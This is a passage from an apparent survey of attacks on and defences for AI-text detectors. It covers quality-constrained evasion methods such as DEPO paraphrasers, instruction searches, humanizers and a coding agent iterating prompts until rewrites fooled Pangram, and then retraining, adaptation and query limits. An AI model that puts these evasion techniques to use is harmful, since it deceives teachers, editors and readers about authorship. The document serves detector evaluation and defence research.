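| B | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.25 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.625 | 0.65 | 1.10 |

The weighted sum selects A when w is below 0.75, B when w is between 0.75 and 7, and C when w is above 7. The attacker could not guess these thresholds before seeing the candidates. With a quality floor, the attacker only has to decide what quality is acceptable. A floor of 0.85 rules out A and selects B, which has a lower detector score than C.

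A quality floor can also select candidates that no weighted sum would. Suppose a fourth instruction, D, has a detector score of 0.45 and a quality of 0.92. D beats B only if w is above 10 and beats C only if w is below 5, so no weighted sum selects it, but a floor of 0.91 does.

One drawback of floors is that quality above them doesn't count. With a floor of 0.85, an instruction at 0.86 beats one at 0.95 if the first has a slightly lower detector score. Another is that measurement error can let through an instruction below the floor. If the standard error is 0.02, an instruction with a true quality of 0.84 passes about 31% of the time. The winner's quality therefore has to be measured again on new tasks, just as its detection rate does. Shi and colleagues' filter against copying is a floor of this sort, though it covers only one fault.

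Weights can also mislead when the two quantities vary by different amounts. Zheng chose among saved versions of the model by giving evasion a weight of 0.6 and similarity 0.4, but similarity could hardly have affected the choice. Between the weakest and strongest settings of the finished system, the detector's mean score fell by 0.63 and similarity by only 0.02, which is a gain of 0.38 against a loss of 0.008 in the weighted sum.

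DEPO (Detector Evasion Policy Optimization), the method in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, uses a floor to train a paraphraser. It maximises 1 minus the detector's score while requiring an average BERTScore of at least 0.85. Reinforcement learning can't simply discard a bad model as an instruction search discards a bad candidate, so DEPO uses a weight that adjusts itself:

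1. The paraphraser, based on Qwen3-4B, writes eight versions of a machine text.
2. The detector and BERTScore each rate all eight, and DEPO measures how far each version lies above or below the group's average on both.
3. Training favours versions with a high value of (detector advantage) + λ × (BERTScore advantage), where λ starts at 0.
4. If the group's average BERTScore is below 0.85, λ rises. If it is above, λ falls, but never below 0.

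The update in the last step is λ ← max(0, λ − 0.1 × (average BERTScore − 0.85)). A group with an average of 0.80 raises λ by 0.005. Training puts more weight on preserving meaning only when the paraphraser's texts drift too far from the originals.

The next table compares DEPO with paraphrasers trained on fixed weighted sums. All used MAGE's classifier as the search detector, and the test covered 1,600 machine texts. The model judge produced the last column, using the smaller set of 300.

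| Method | BERTScore | Evasion at a threshold of 0.5 | Evasion at a 1% false positive rate | Judge (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain paraphrase | 0.854 | 3.0% | 27.6% | 4.96 |
| Detector score only | 0.798 | 89.5% | 99.5% | 4.89 |
| BERTScore weight 0.1 | 0.805 | 91.3% | 99.4% | 4.86 |
| BERTScore weight 0.3 | 0.834 | 76.8% | 95.3% | 4.93 |
| BERTScore weight 0.5 | 0.837 | 34.7% | 66.8% | 4.90 |
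| DEPO, floor of 0.85 | 0.857 | 72.5% | 95.7% | 4.94 |

DEPO was the only trained paraphraser here that combined strong evasion with a BERTScore above the floor. The study treats this as evidence that fixed weights control meaning poorly. But the paraphraser trained with a weight of 0.5 did worse than DEPO on both evasion and BERTScore, so DEPO's texts would have earned a higher weighted sum whatever the weights. That training run evidently failed to maximize its weighted sum well, and another run might have done better. The comparison shows that a floor is easier to use, but a weighted sum might still reach the same result.

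DEPO's floor is also weaker than it sounds. It applies only to the average, so one text could score 0.49 if nine others scored 0.89, for an average of 0.85. The floor doesn't hold for every new kind of text either. DEPO's average BERTScore on academic peer reviews was 0.825, although plain paraphrasing didn't reach the floor there either. A rewrite could even reverse a claim and stay well above the floor, since the swapped vaccine sentence scored 0.934.

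The floor prevented a clear loss of meaning as measured by BERTScore, but the model judge rated the paraphraser trained on the detector's score alone only 0.05 points worse than DEPO. No human readers compared the two.

### When the search ignores quality

SHADE, Tommasel and Rodriguez's entry in the 2026 Voight-Kampff contest, used 1 minus the search detector's score as its reward, with no direct measure of quality. The trained generator wrote shorter and less varied texts in simpler language. Such texts can be fluent, so perplexity would not reveal the loss of diversity, or that the texts may cover less of the request.

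The only protection for text quality was a small penalty for drifting from the original model. Tommasel and Rodriguez found that this penalty improved the texts, though many people who use this training method leave it out. It protects quality indirectly, by keeping the generator close to a model that already writes well, but it discourages useful changes as much as harmful ones.

Zheng's experiments show how easy evasion becomes when a system may ignore the original's content. Zheng's system converts a text into vectors, adds an amount of random noise set by γ, and removes the noise in 64 steps while steering towards human style. To preserve the content, a separate language model supplies a representation of the original. Zheng trained the system on 436,000 pairs of human texts and machine rewrites, and tested it on 1,000 Chinese machine texts, all of which the search detector had flagged.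 For the row without detector reward, Zheng removed the part of the training that lowers the detector's score.

| Method | Evasion | Embedding similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, γ = 6.0 | 52.6% | 0.942 | 20.3 |
| Full system, γ = 6.5 | 79.7% | 0.935 | 21.1 |
| Full system, γ = 7.0 | 94.6% | 0.928 | 21.2 |
| No detector reward, γ = 6.5 | 89.4% | 0.928 | 26.4 |
| No detector reward, γ = 7.0 | 92.4% | 0.921 | 26.1 |
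| Content from an early layer, γ = 7.0 | 100% | 0.900 | 106.9 |
| No content representation, γ = 7.0 | 99.9% | 0.731 | 132.7 |
| Translation into English and back | 82.6% | 0.852 | 14.6 |

Without any representation of the content, 99.9% of texts evaded the detector, but their perplexity was 132.7. An attacker who looked only at the evasion rate would have chosen this version over the full system. Embedding similarity wouldn't always have revealed the problem. When Zheng took the content representation from an early layer of the language model, similarity was still 0.900, higher than for translation into English and back, but the perplexity of 107 suggests the text had become hard to read. The similarity embeddings and the content representation both came from Qwen models, which may have favoured Zheng's system.

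Training a paraphraser to evade a detector can damage any aspect of quality that the quality measure doesn't cover. The DEPO study shows how each paraphraser rewrote a short news item about the rower Emma Twigg, whom Snoop Dogg had wrongly congratulated on an Olympic gold medal. The version trained on detector scores alone ended with the words "clarified she'd actually finished 20th, not won, gold". The one with a BERTScore weight of 0.5 wrote a good paraphrase but added a remark praising its own accuracy and natural style. The text still had a BERTScore of 0.888, and the detector gave it a human probability of 1.000. The paraphraser from *StealthRL* kept the opening sentence, which is fluent and true, but dropped the rest of the story, including the mistaken congratulations. These are single examples from an appendix, so they don't show how common such faults are.

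These measures cover register less than any other part of quality. The rules found by Park and colleagues' FAILOpt included using humour, irony or jargon. Humour may suit an answer in an online forum, but not an answer to a patient's question about a diagnosis, and jargon defeats the purpose of ELI5, short for "explain like I'm five". Instructions to write like an old novel have the same drawback. A search keeps such rules because they lower the detector's score, and filtering by perplexity or similarity would not reliably remove them. An attacker could instruct a model judge to assess tone as well, but none of the instruction searches described here did so.

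### Whether evasion has to cost quality

Within a single method, stronger evasion usually lowers text quality. Raising γ from 6.0 to 7.0 increased evasion from 53% to 95% but reduced similarity, and Zheng's raters noticed a loss of both fluency and content between 6.5 and 7.0. They also rated the texts as more human, with the average rising from 3.54 to 3.96 out of 5. DEPO's results follow the same pattern when the floor changes. The next table shows the average probability of human authorship that the search detector gave to 640 DEPO texts.

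| BERTScore floor | Average BERTScore | Probability of human authorship |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.811 | 0.867 |
| 0.85 | 0.858 | 0.707 |
| 0.90 | 0.909 | 0.019 |

The collapse at 0.90 may reflect a limitation of BERTScore more than a hard limit on evading detection while preserving quality. Plain paraphrases averaged 0.854 on BERTScore, yet the model judge gave them 4.96 out of 5 for meaning. A floor of 0.90 therefore rules out much ordinary, faithful rewording. The paraphraser has to stay so close to the machine's wording that it keeps whatever the detector recognises. A floor based on whether each claim survives could protect the content much more strictly and still leave room to rewrite the sentences.

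Comparisons between methods are also evidence against a general trade-off between evasion and similarity to the original text. Plain paraphrases and DEPO's texts had almost the same BERTScore, but 3.0% of the paraphrases and 72.5% of DEPO's texts evaded the detector at a threshold of 0.5. In Zheng's test, translation into English and back achieved about the same evasion as the full system at γ = 6.5, but its similarity was 0.852, compared with 0.935 for the full system. Low similarity doesn't guarantee evasion either, since texts from *StealthRL*'s paraphraser had an average BERTScore of only 0.613 in the DEPO study, and 2.1% of them evaded the detector at the 0.5 threshold.

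Feedback from the detector can even improve quality. At γ = 7.0, removing the detector reward from Zheng's system lowered evasion only from 94.6% to 92.4%, but it raised perplexity from 21.2 to 26.1 and lowered similarity from 0.928 to 0.921. At γ = 6.5, evasion was ten points higher without the reward. Zheng suggests that the reward trains the system to evade detection by changing style efficiently, without needing to distort the content.

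However, the same γ changes the text by different amounts in the two versions, so it is fairer to compare them at equal similarity. At a similarity of 0.928, the version with the detector reward had 94.6% evasion and the one without it had 89.4%. The version with the reward was also more fluent, as measured by perplexity.

The experiment has other limits. Zheng trained the smaller versions for fewer steps than the full system and reports one training run of each. The version without the reward still learned from examples of what the detector accepts, because Zheng had used the same detector to select the training pairs, keeping only human texts that scored below 0.1 and machine texts that scored above 0.9.

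Text can be good and still score low on a detector, as human writing shows. The best detectors in the tests by Desai and colleagues almost never flagged human texts, many of which must have been well written. But a given generator and search method may not be able to find text like that. Tommasel and Rodriguez describe a 2025 contest entry that relied on repeated translation and produced texts with awkward phrasing, repetition and grammatical errors. Such errors can lower a detector's score, but text can also score low without them.

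How much DEPO's quality floor reduces evasion also depends on the detector. Against MAGE's classifier, which missed under 1% of the unaltered texts at a threshold of 0.5, evasion fell from 89.5% with training on the detector's score alone to 72.5% with the floor. In a second experiment, the researchers trained DEPO against RADAR on texts from RAID. RADAR missed 44% of those texts before any attack, and the floor reduced evasion only from 98.3% to 95.2%. The two experiments also used different texts, so the detector may not explain the whole difference. But a text needs few changes to evade a weak detector, so an attacker can be strict about quality and lose little evasion.

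## Retraining the detector and limiting access to its scores

A defender who has an evasive instruction can generate thousands of texts with it, label them "machine" and retrain the detector on them. A defender can also try to prevent the search by limiting how often people may query the detector and how much information it returns each time.

### Training on the attack's own output

Park and colleagues retrained the RoBERTa classifier that FAILOpt had evaded, using answers to 2,000 ELI5 questions that weren't in its original training data. Each question had one answer from a person, one from GPT-3.5 with the ordinary prompt, and one from GPT-3.5 with four rules from a single FAILOpt run. Two of the rules called for humour or irony, one for jargon and detailed examples, and one for a clear structure. Retraining took less than an hour on two graphics cards. The table shows the classifier's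 AUROC before and after retraining, on texts from the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

| Attack | ELI5: before | ELI5: after | XSum: before | XSum: after | SQuAD: before | SQuAD: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.862 | 0.989 | 0.918 | 0.990 |
| GPT-3.5 paraphrases its own text | 0.955 | 1.000 | 0.853 | 0.986 | 0.897 | 0.989 |
| Search by Shi and colleagues | 0.941 | 1.000 | 0.728 | 0.988 | 0.881 | 0.987 |
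| SICO | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.839 | 0.981 | 0.387 | 0.988 |
| FAILOpt | 0.625 | 1.000 | 0.640 | 0.990 | 0.445 | 0.989 |
| DIPPER | 0.931 | 0.997 | 0.802 | 0.948 | 0.828 | 0.902 |

The retrained classifier detected nearly all the prompt attacks, including SICO's, although it was trained on none of SICO's texts. It also performed better on news and Wikipedia articles after training only on answers to questions.

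After retraining, the classifier was still weakest on texts from DIPPER, which rewrites GPT-3.5's text with a different model. With the March version of GPT-3.5, the AUROC on Wikipedia articles that DIPPER had rewritten rose only from 0.848 to 0.854. All the new machine-written training texts came from GPT-3.5, so the classifier probably learned what GPT-3.5's answers have in common under different prompts, and DIPPER's rewriting removes some of those common features. Adding more training data made the classifier slightly worse on DIPPER's texts.

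Some of the gains came mostly from retraining on ordinary data rather than from FAILOpt. Park and colleagues also retrained the classifier on only human and ordinary machine answers, and measured the average probability of human authorship that each version gave to attacked texts. For the search by Shi and colleagues, this probability fell from 12.8% to 1.0% without FAILOpt texts and to 0.5% with them. Against SICO, however, the FAILOpt texts were essential: the probability stayed at 30.7% without them and fell to 0.7% with them. A defender may therefore gain a lot from fresh ordinary data alone, but defending against some attacks requires examples of unusual prompting.

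The attacked texts in these tests came from searches against the old classifier. An attacker would next search against the new one, but Park and colleagues don't report such a search. Galat and Rizoiu's study gives reason to expect that some of these searches would succeed, because instructions in that study got past a classifier that had already been retrained.

### Adding a second detector

Lu and colleagues dealt with SICO by adding a separate detector. They trained a RoBERTa classifier on 5,000 human texts and 5,000 SICO texts, which they generated with three prompts not used in the test. They ran it alongside OpenAI's GPT-2 detector and took the higher of the two scores, assuming that both detectors would score human text low. The next table shows the AUROC of the GPT-2 detector alone and of the pair.

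| Task | Detector | Ordinary machine text | SICO, paraphrasing | SICO, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | GPT-2 detector | 0.848 | 0.332 | 0.099 |
| | Pair | 0.842 | 0.762 | 0.691 |
| Questions | GPT-2 detector | 0.906 | 0.576 | 0.489 |
| | Pair | 0.892 | 0.815 | 0.784 |
| Reviews | GPT-2 detector | 0.952 | 0.264 | 0.619 |
| | Pair | 0.949 | 0.782 | 0.834 |

The pair did much better against SICO, and its performance on ordinary machine text barely dropped. But an AUROC of 0.762 is still poor, and LogRank's results show that a detector at that level may catch very few machine texts at a low false positive rate. Lu and colleagues report no detection rates for the pair.

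Lu and colleagues avoided training a single detector on both kinds of text because they found that adding SICO texts made a detector worse at recognising ordinary machine text. Park and colleagues found no such trade-off when they trained on both kinds. Lu and colleagues don't give figures for the single detector, so it's hard to say why the results differ. The mix of training data may matter, since Park and colleagues' detector also got worse at recognising ordinary text when it was trained without ordinary answers.

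Taking the higher score can raise the false positive rate. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts and they flag different ones, the pair flags 2%. Adding a detector for every new attack would keep increasing false positives unless the operator raised the thresholds. The two scores also need to be on comparable scales, or one detector will determine nearly every result.

### Training against an adversary

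A developer can also attack the detector during training. RADAR (2023) trains a detector and a paraphraser against each other. The paraphraser learns to lower the detector's score, and the detector learns to recognise the paraphraser's latest texts. In principle, this gives the detector a steady supply of difficult examples without anyone having to collect them.

Later tests suggest that RADAR's robustness came with many false alarms. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) ran it on student essays at its default threshold. It flagged 71% of unaltered machine-written essays, 79% of those rewritten by humanizers, and 52% of human essays. At a threshold that flagged only 5% of human essays, it caught 5% of the rewritten ones. The testers work for Pangram Labs, a competitor. Still, their result makes the high detection rates that Zhou and colleagues reported for RADAR on SICO's texts look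 less impressive, because that study didn't report false positives.

DAMAGE, Pangram's detector from that paper, is a classifier built on a 12-billion-parameter language model. Masrour and colleagues examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasers, sorted them into three tiers by fluency and faithfulness, and used texts from the best tier for training. They rewrote both human and machine documents and left the labels unchanged, so a rewritten human essay still counted as human. The detector therefore had to find signs of machine authorship that remained after the rewriting, rather than signs of the humanizer.

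These are the vendor's own results, compared with the same detector trained without humanized text:

| Measure | Without humanized text | DAMAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten machine essays caught, default threshold | 73.1% | 97.5% |
| Human essays wrongly flagged, default threshold | 0.27% | 3.40% |
| Rewritten machine essays caught, 5% false positive rate | 95.7% | 98.3% |

At the default threshold, DAMAGE caught 24 percentage points more of the rewritten essays than the old detector, but it made over twelve times as many false positives. When both detectors had the same false positive rate, the gain was only 2.5 points, so lowering the old detector's threshold could have produced most of the apparent improvement. When Masrour and colleagues trained on all three tiers of humanizer, the false positive rate rose to 6%.

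Masrour and colleagues then attacked DAMAGE by fine-tuning GPT-4o on humanized texts that the detector had missed, each paired with the machine text it came from. Without further training, DAMAGE still caught 93.2% of 2,000 essays that this model had rewritten. The rewriting also made the essays less fluent. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred the rewritten version for fluency in only 14% of comparisons.

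But this attack was fairly mild. The paraphraser learned from one batch of successes and got no feedback on its own attempts, whereas a search would keep querying the detector and build on whatever worked.

### Current vendors' claims and outside checks

Commercial developers now present this kind of preparation as routine. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026) attributes that detector's robustness to red teaming at several levels, in which developers attack their own system to find its weaknesses. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) claims better robustness to attacks than Pangram 3 had. It reports an AUROC of 0.9916, a false positive rate of 0.0041% and a false negative rate (the share of machine texts missed) of 0.3396%.

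Those three figures can't all describe the same scores on the same texts. A detector that catches 99.66% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 0.0041% has an AUROC of at least

(1 − 0.000041) × 0.9966 = 0.9966

because the curve can't fall below that detection rate at any higher false positive rate. The AUROC presumably comes from a harder set of texts or from a different kind of score.

Outside tests support the low false positive rate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period, in which any flag was almost certainly an error. At the company's rate, about one error would be expected, so the results are compatible. However, Pangram 4 caught only 70.8% of machine texts in languages other than English, far below what the company's overall figure would suggest.

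*Synthetic Sources* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero both correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 texts from recent generators. With no errors in 200 texts, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The human texts came from RAID, a public dataset that Masrour and colleagues had used in part to train Pangram's 2025 detector, so these texts may have been easier to classify than new ones. Neither study describes a test against an attack, so neither supports the claims about robustness.

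Test results also go out of date quickly. In *AI Detection*, an undated company page, GPTZero says it updates its detector partly because of new humanizing techniques. It criticizes researchers for treating detectors as if they never changed, and asks them to state which version they tested. The request is fair, since an update can make a successful attack fail or a failed one succeed.

### Adapting to the texts people submit

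Retraining takes time. In March 2026, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.4, Ren, Raghavan and Garg had several models write 100 scientific abstracts each (*Hitting a Moving Target*, 2026). Pangram 3.2 was near-perfect on the older models but labelled only 34% of GPT-5.4's abstracts as machine-written or machine-assisted. At the time of this test, Pangram had reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's texts. Ren and colleagues suggest that their prompt or the length of the texts may explain the gap. The version of Pangram released in May did much better.

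An attacker can react to a detector immediately, while the defender first has to find and label examples of the new attack. Ren and colleagues propose test-time adaptation, in which the detector learns from unlabelled texts as people submit them. A single evasive text may look human, but if many people use the same humanizer, the submissions will contain a cluster of similar texts that is absent from known human writing.

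Their main method needs a collection of texts known to be human and a batch of submissions without labels. It looks for a classifier that passes all the known human texts and as few of the submissions as possible. Suppose a share h of the submissions is human, a share m is ordinary machine text and a share e is evasive machine text. A classifier that passes every human text passes this share of the batch:

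h + m × (ordinary machine texts passed) + e × (evasive machine texts passed)

If the classifier passes all human writing, the total number of texts it passes is lowest when no machine text gets through. Suppose 40 of 100 submissions are human and the classifier passes 55, including all 40 human texts. The other 15 are machine texts, and training can reduce that number without anyone knowing which texts they are.

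The algorithm alternates between estimating what share of the batch is human-written and training the classifier. After each estimate, it sets aside that share of the batch, choosing the submissions that look most human, and trains the classifier to treat the rest as machine text. It then estimates the share again with the improved classifier.

The guarantee holds only if some classifier can separate the two kinds of text and human submissions resemble the known human collection. If people start to write about a new subject or in a new style, their texts will look like a cluster outside that collection, and the classifier may learn to reject them.

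Ren and colleagues tested the method on abstracts from 2020. To produce evasive text, they had Claude Code, a coding agent, write instructions for an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to rewrite machine-written abstracts. Claude Code then looked at the rewritten abstracts and the detector's predictions, and revised its instructions until most of the rewrites evaded the detector. This loop resembles GEPA's reflection, but uses an agent instead of a fixed optimiser.

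Pangram 3 detected 96.0% of ordinary machine-written abstracts. Its detection rate on the evasive ones was 27.0%, counting texts labelled "AI-assisted" as half detected, while the adapted detector caught 93.3%. These results don't show how Pangram 4 would perform. The comparison favours the adapted detector in one way, because it had trained on many unlabelled sentences written with the same evasive instruction and Pangram had seen none. But the adapted detector also had the harder task of judging single sentences, while Pangram judged whole abstracts.

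The contest ran for three rounds, and the agent searched for a new instruction in each. In the last round, a conventional classifier trained on labelled texts from all the earlier rounds caught 49.2% of the new evasive sentences, while the adapted detector caught 99%. The adapted detector's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on human and machine text, was 94.4%, so it must have wrongly flagged about 10% of the human sentences. The conventional classifier wrongly flagged about the same share. That error rate may be acceptable for estimating how much machine text a journal receives, but not for accusing an author over one sentence.

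Ren and colleagues also checked whether the evasive instructions worked by destroying the abstracts' content. GPT-5.5 compared 100 originals with their rewrites and scored the rewrites for added and missing information. The rewrites kept most of the content, and kept it better than texts produced with the ordinary prompt had kept the content of the human abstracts. One instruction from the third round caused more additions and omissions, but even with that instruction, texts with more errors weren't more likely to evade detection. No human experts checked the rewrites, and a model judge may miss small technical errors.

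Retraining seemed to make evasion harder. The agent needed 10 candidate instructions to get past Pangram, 15 to get past the retrained classifier in the second round, and 35 in the third. But these numbers are only a rough indication of retraining's effect, because Pangram is a different detector from the later classifiers, and Ren and colleagues also changed how they directed the agent.

Test-time adaptation suits a platform that receives thousands of texts much better than a teacher with thirty essays. It also relies on attackers using similar instructions. If every student searched for their own instruction, each one might produce too few texts to form a cluster. Ren and colleagues add that someone could poison the detector by submitting texts chosen to mislead its training. They updated the detector only after the agent had finished searching. They think a constantly changing detector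 would be harder to attack, but they didn't test this.

Human writing also changes over time. In a simulation, a conventional detector trained on abstracts from 2010 recognised 85.9% of human sentences from that year but only 73.4% from 2020. A version of test-time adaptation that starts from known machine text instead of known human text stayed at about 90%. But it was worse at catching machine text, so a defender has to choose which error to protect against.

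### Limiting what each query reveals

Lu and colleagues argue that defenders have the advantage because they can restrict access to the detector to stop attackers from improving their methods. They discuss this only briefly and didn't test it. Four kinds of restriction are possible, and each affects some attacks much more than others. The estimates below are calculated from each attack's published settings.

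**Query caps.** The table shows how long some of the attacks would take against a service that allows each person 100 queries a day.

| Attack | Detector queries | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's search against Pangram, 10 instructions on 15 abstracts | 150 | 2 |
| Instruction search by Shi and colleagues | 2,550 | 26 |
| FAILOpt, with 50 tasks per list | 5,500 | 55 |
| Token-by-token paraphrase of one 300-token text | 15,000 | 150 |
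| Training *StealthRL*'s paraphraser, per detector | 240,000 | 2,400 |

A daily cap on queries rules out the token-by-token attack and makes it impractical to train a paraphraser. It also limits word substitution, which takes 70 queries per text, to one text a day. But it barely delays the agent, which needs few queries because it learns from the texts as well as their scores. The cap also no longer matters once an attacker has found an instruction that evades the detector. And it would inconvenience a teacher with 150 essays to check.

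Returning only a yes or no instead of a score would seriously hinder SICO, which changes one word or sentence at a time. If a text scores 0.99, hardly any single synonym will change the verdict, so SICO couldn't use the verdict to identify which synonyms help. The search by Shi and colleagues would lose the ranking it uses to choose example passages. FAILOpt wouldn't be affected, since it only counts how many texts the detector flags.

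Pangram gives a label and a score for each window of text, which reveals much more than a single label for the whole text would. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) used only the labels, to calculate the share of each book's windows that weren't labelled human, so Pangram could have withheld the scores without affecting the research. But labels for separate windows also help an attacker. In a text with ten windows, the number flagged can range from zero to ten, so an attacker can use it as a rough score.

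A service can add random noise to each score, but this has little effect on a search that averages over many tasks, because scores already vary widely from text to text. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance of each score rises from 0.09 to 0.10, so the attacker needs about 11% more tasks to reach the same precision.

Noise is a much bigger problem for an attack that compares small edits. To detect a difference of 0.02 between two versions of a text with a standard error of 0.01, the attacker would have to submit each version 200 times. If the service derives the noise from the text itself, so that the same text always gets the same score, repeated queries don't help. But noise also affects honest users, because a text close to the threshold might be flagged or cleared by chance, which would be hard to defend in a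 disciplinary hearing.

If a service requires accounts and logs queries, it can link each user's queries and look for signs of a search, such as hundreds of different answers to the same 50 questions. The logged texts from a search would also be good material for retraining, since many of them come from instructions designed to evade that detector. An attacker can spread queries over several accounts to avoid being noticed, which also weakens a cap on queries. A short search like the agent's would be harder to detect, with only about ten versions of each of 15 abstracts. Logging also means storing students' essays and unpublished manuscripts, which their authors may not have agreed to.

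None of these restrictions affects a search on a detector that runs on the attacker's own computer, so how much they help depends on how well evasion transfers from that detector to the restricted one. In Lu and colleagues' tests, a prompt found with a free classifier evaded GPTZero about as well as one found with GPTZero itself, which undermines their argument that restricting access gives defenders the advantage. If evasion transfers less well to the best current detectors, restricting access to them would help more, because an attacker would have to query them directly to find out what works.

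### Auditors need access too

Limiting daily queries may hinder outside testers even more than attackers, because showing that errors are rare takes far more queries than finding one instruction that works. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false positive rate is no higher than the 0.0041% claimed for Pangram 4, a tester would have to check about 73,000 human texts without a single false positive. At 100 queries a day, this would take two years, while the agent's search would take two days.

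Cost already limits such tests. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* ran Pangram 4 on only part of its sample and cut each page to 750 words because Pangram charges by the word. Ren and colleagues used free credits from Pangram and still published results unfavourable to the company, but a vendor that decides who gets credits could refuse critics. Developers face access limits too. Masrour and colleagues could collect only a little humanized text for training because most humanizers cap monthly use.

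Coarse answers would also make audits less informative. With only yes-or-no verdicts, a tester can't calculate an AUROC or find out how many more machine texts the detector would catch at a different threshold. Someone accused because of a score would also find that score harder to challenge.

A vendor could cap the public's queries and return only coarse answers, while giving registered testers full scores, a high query limit and a fixed version of the detector. Those testers would need to be free to attack the detector and publish what they find, because independent checks of Pangram 4 have so far used ordinary text. The vendor would still decide who counts as a tester, unless a university consortium or a public body did.
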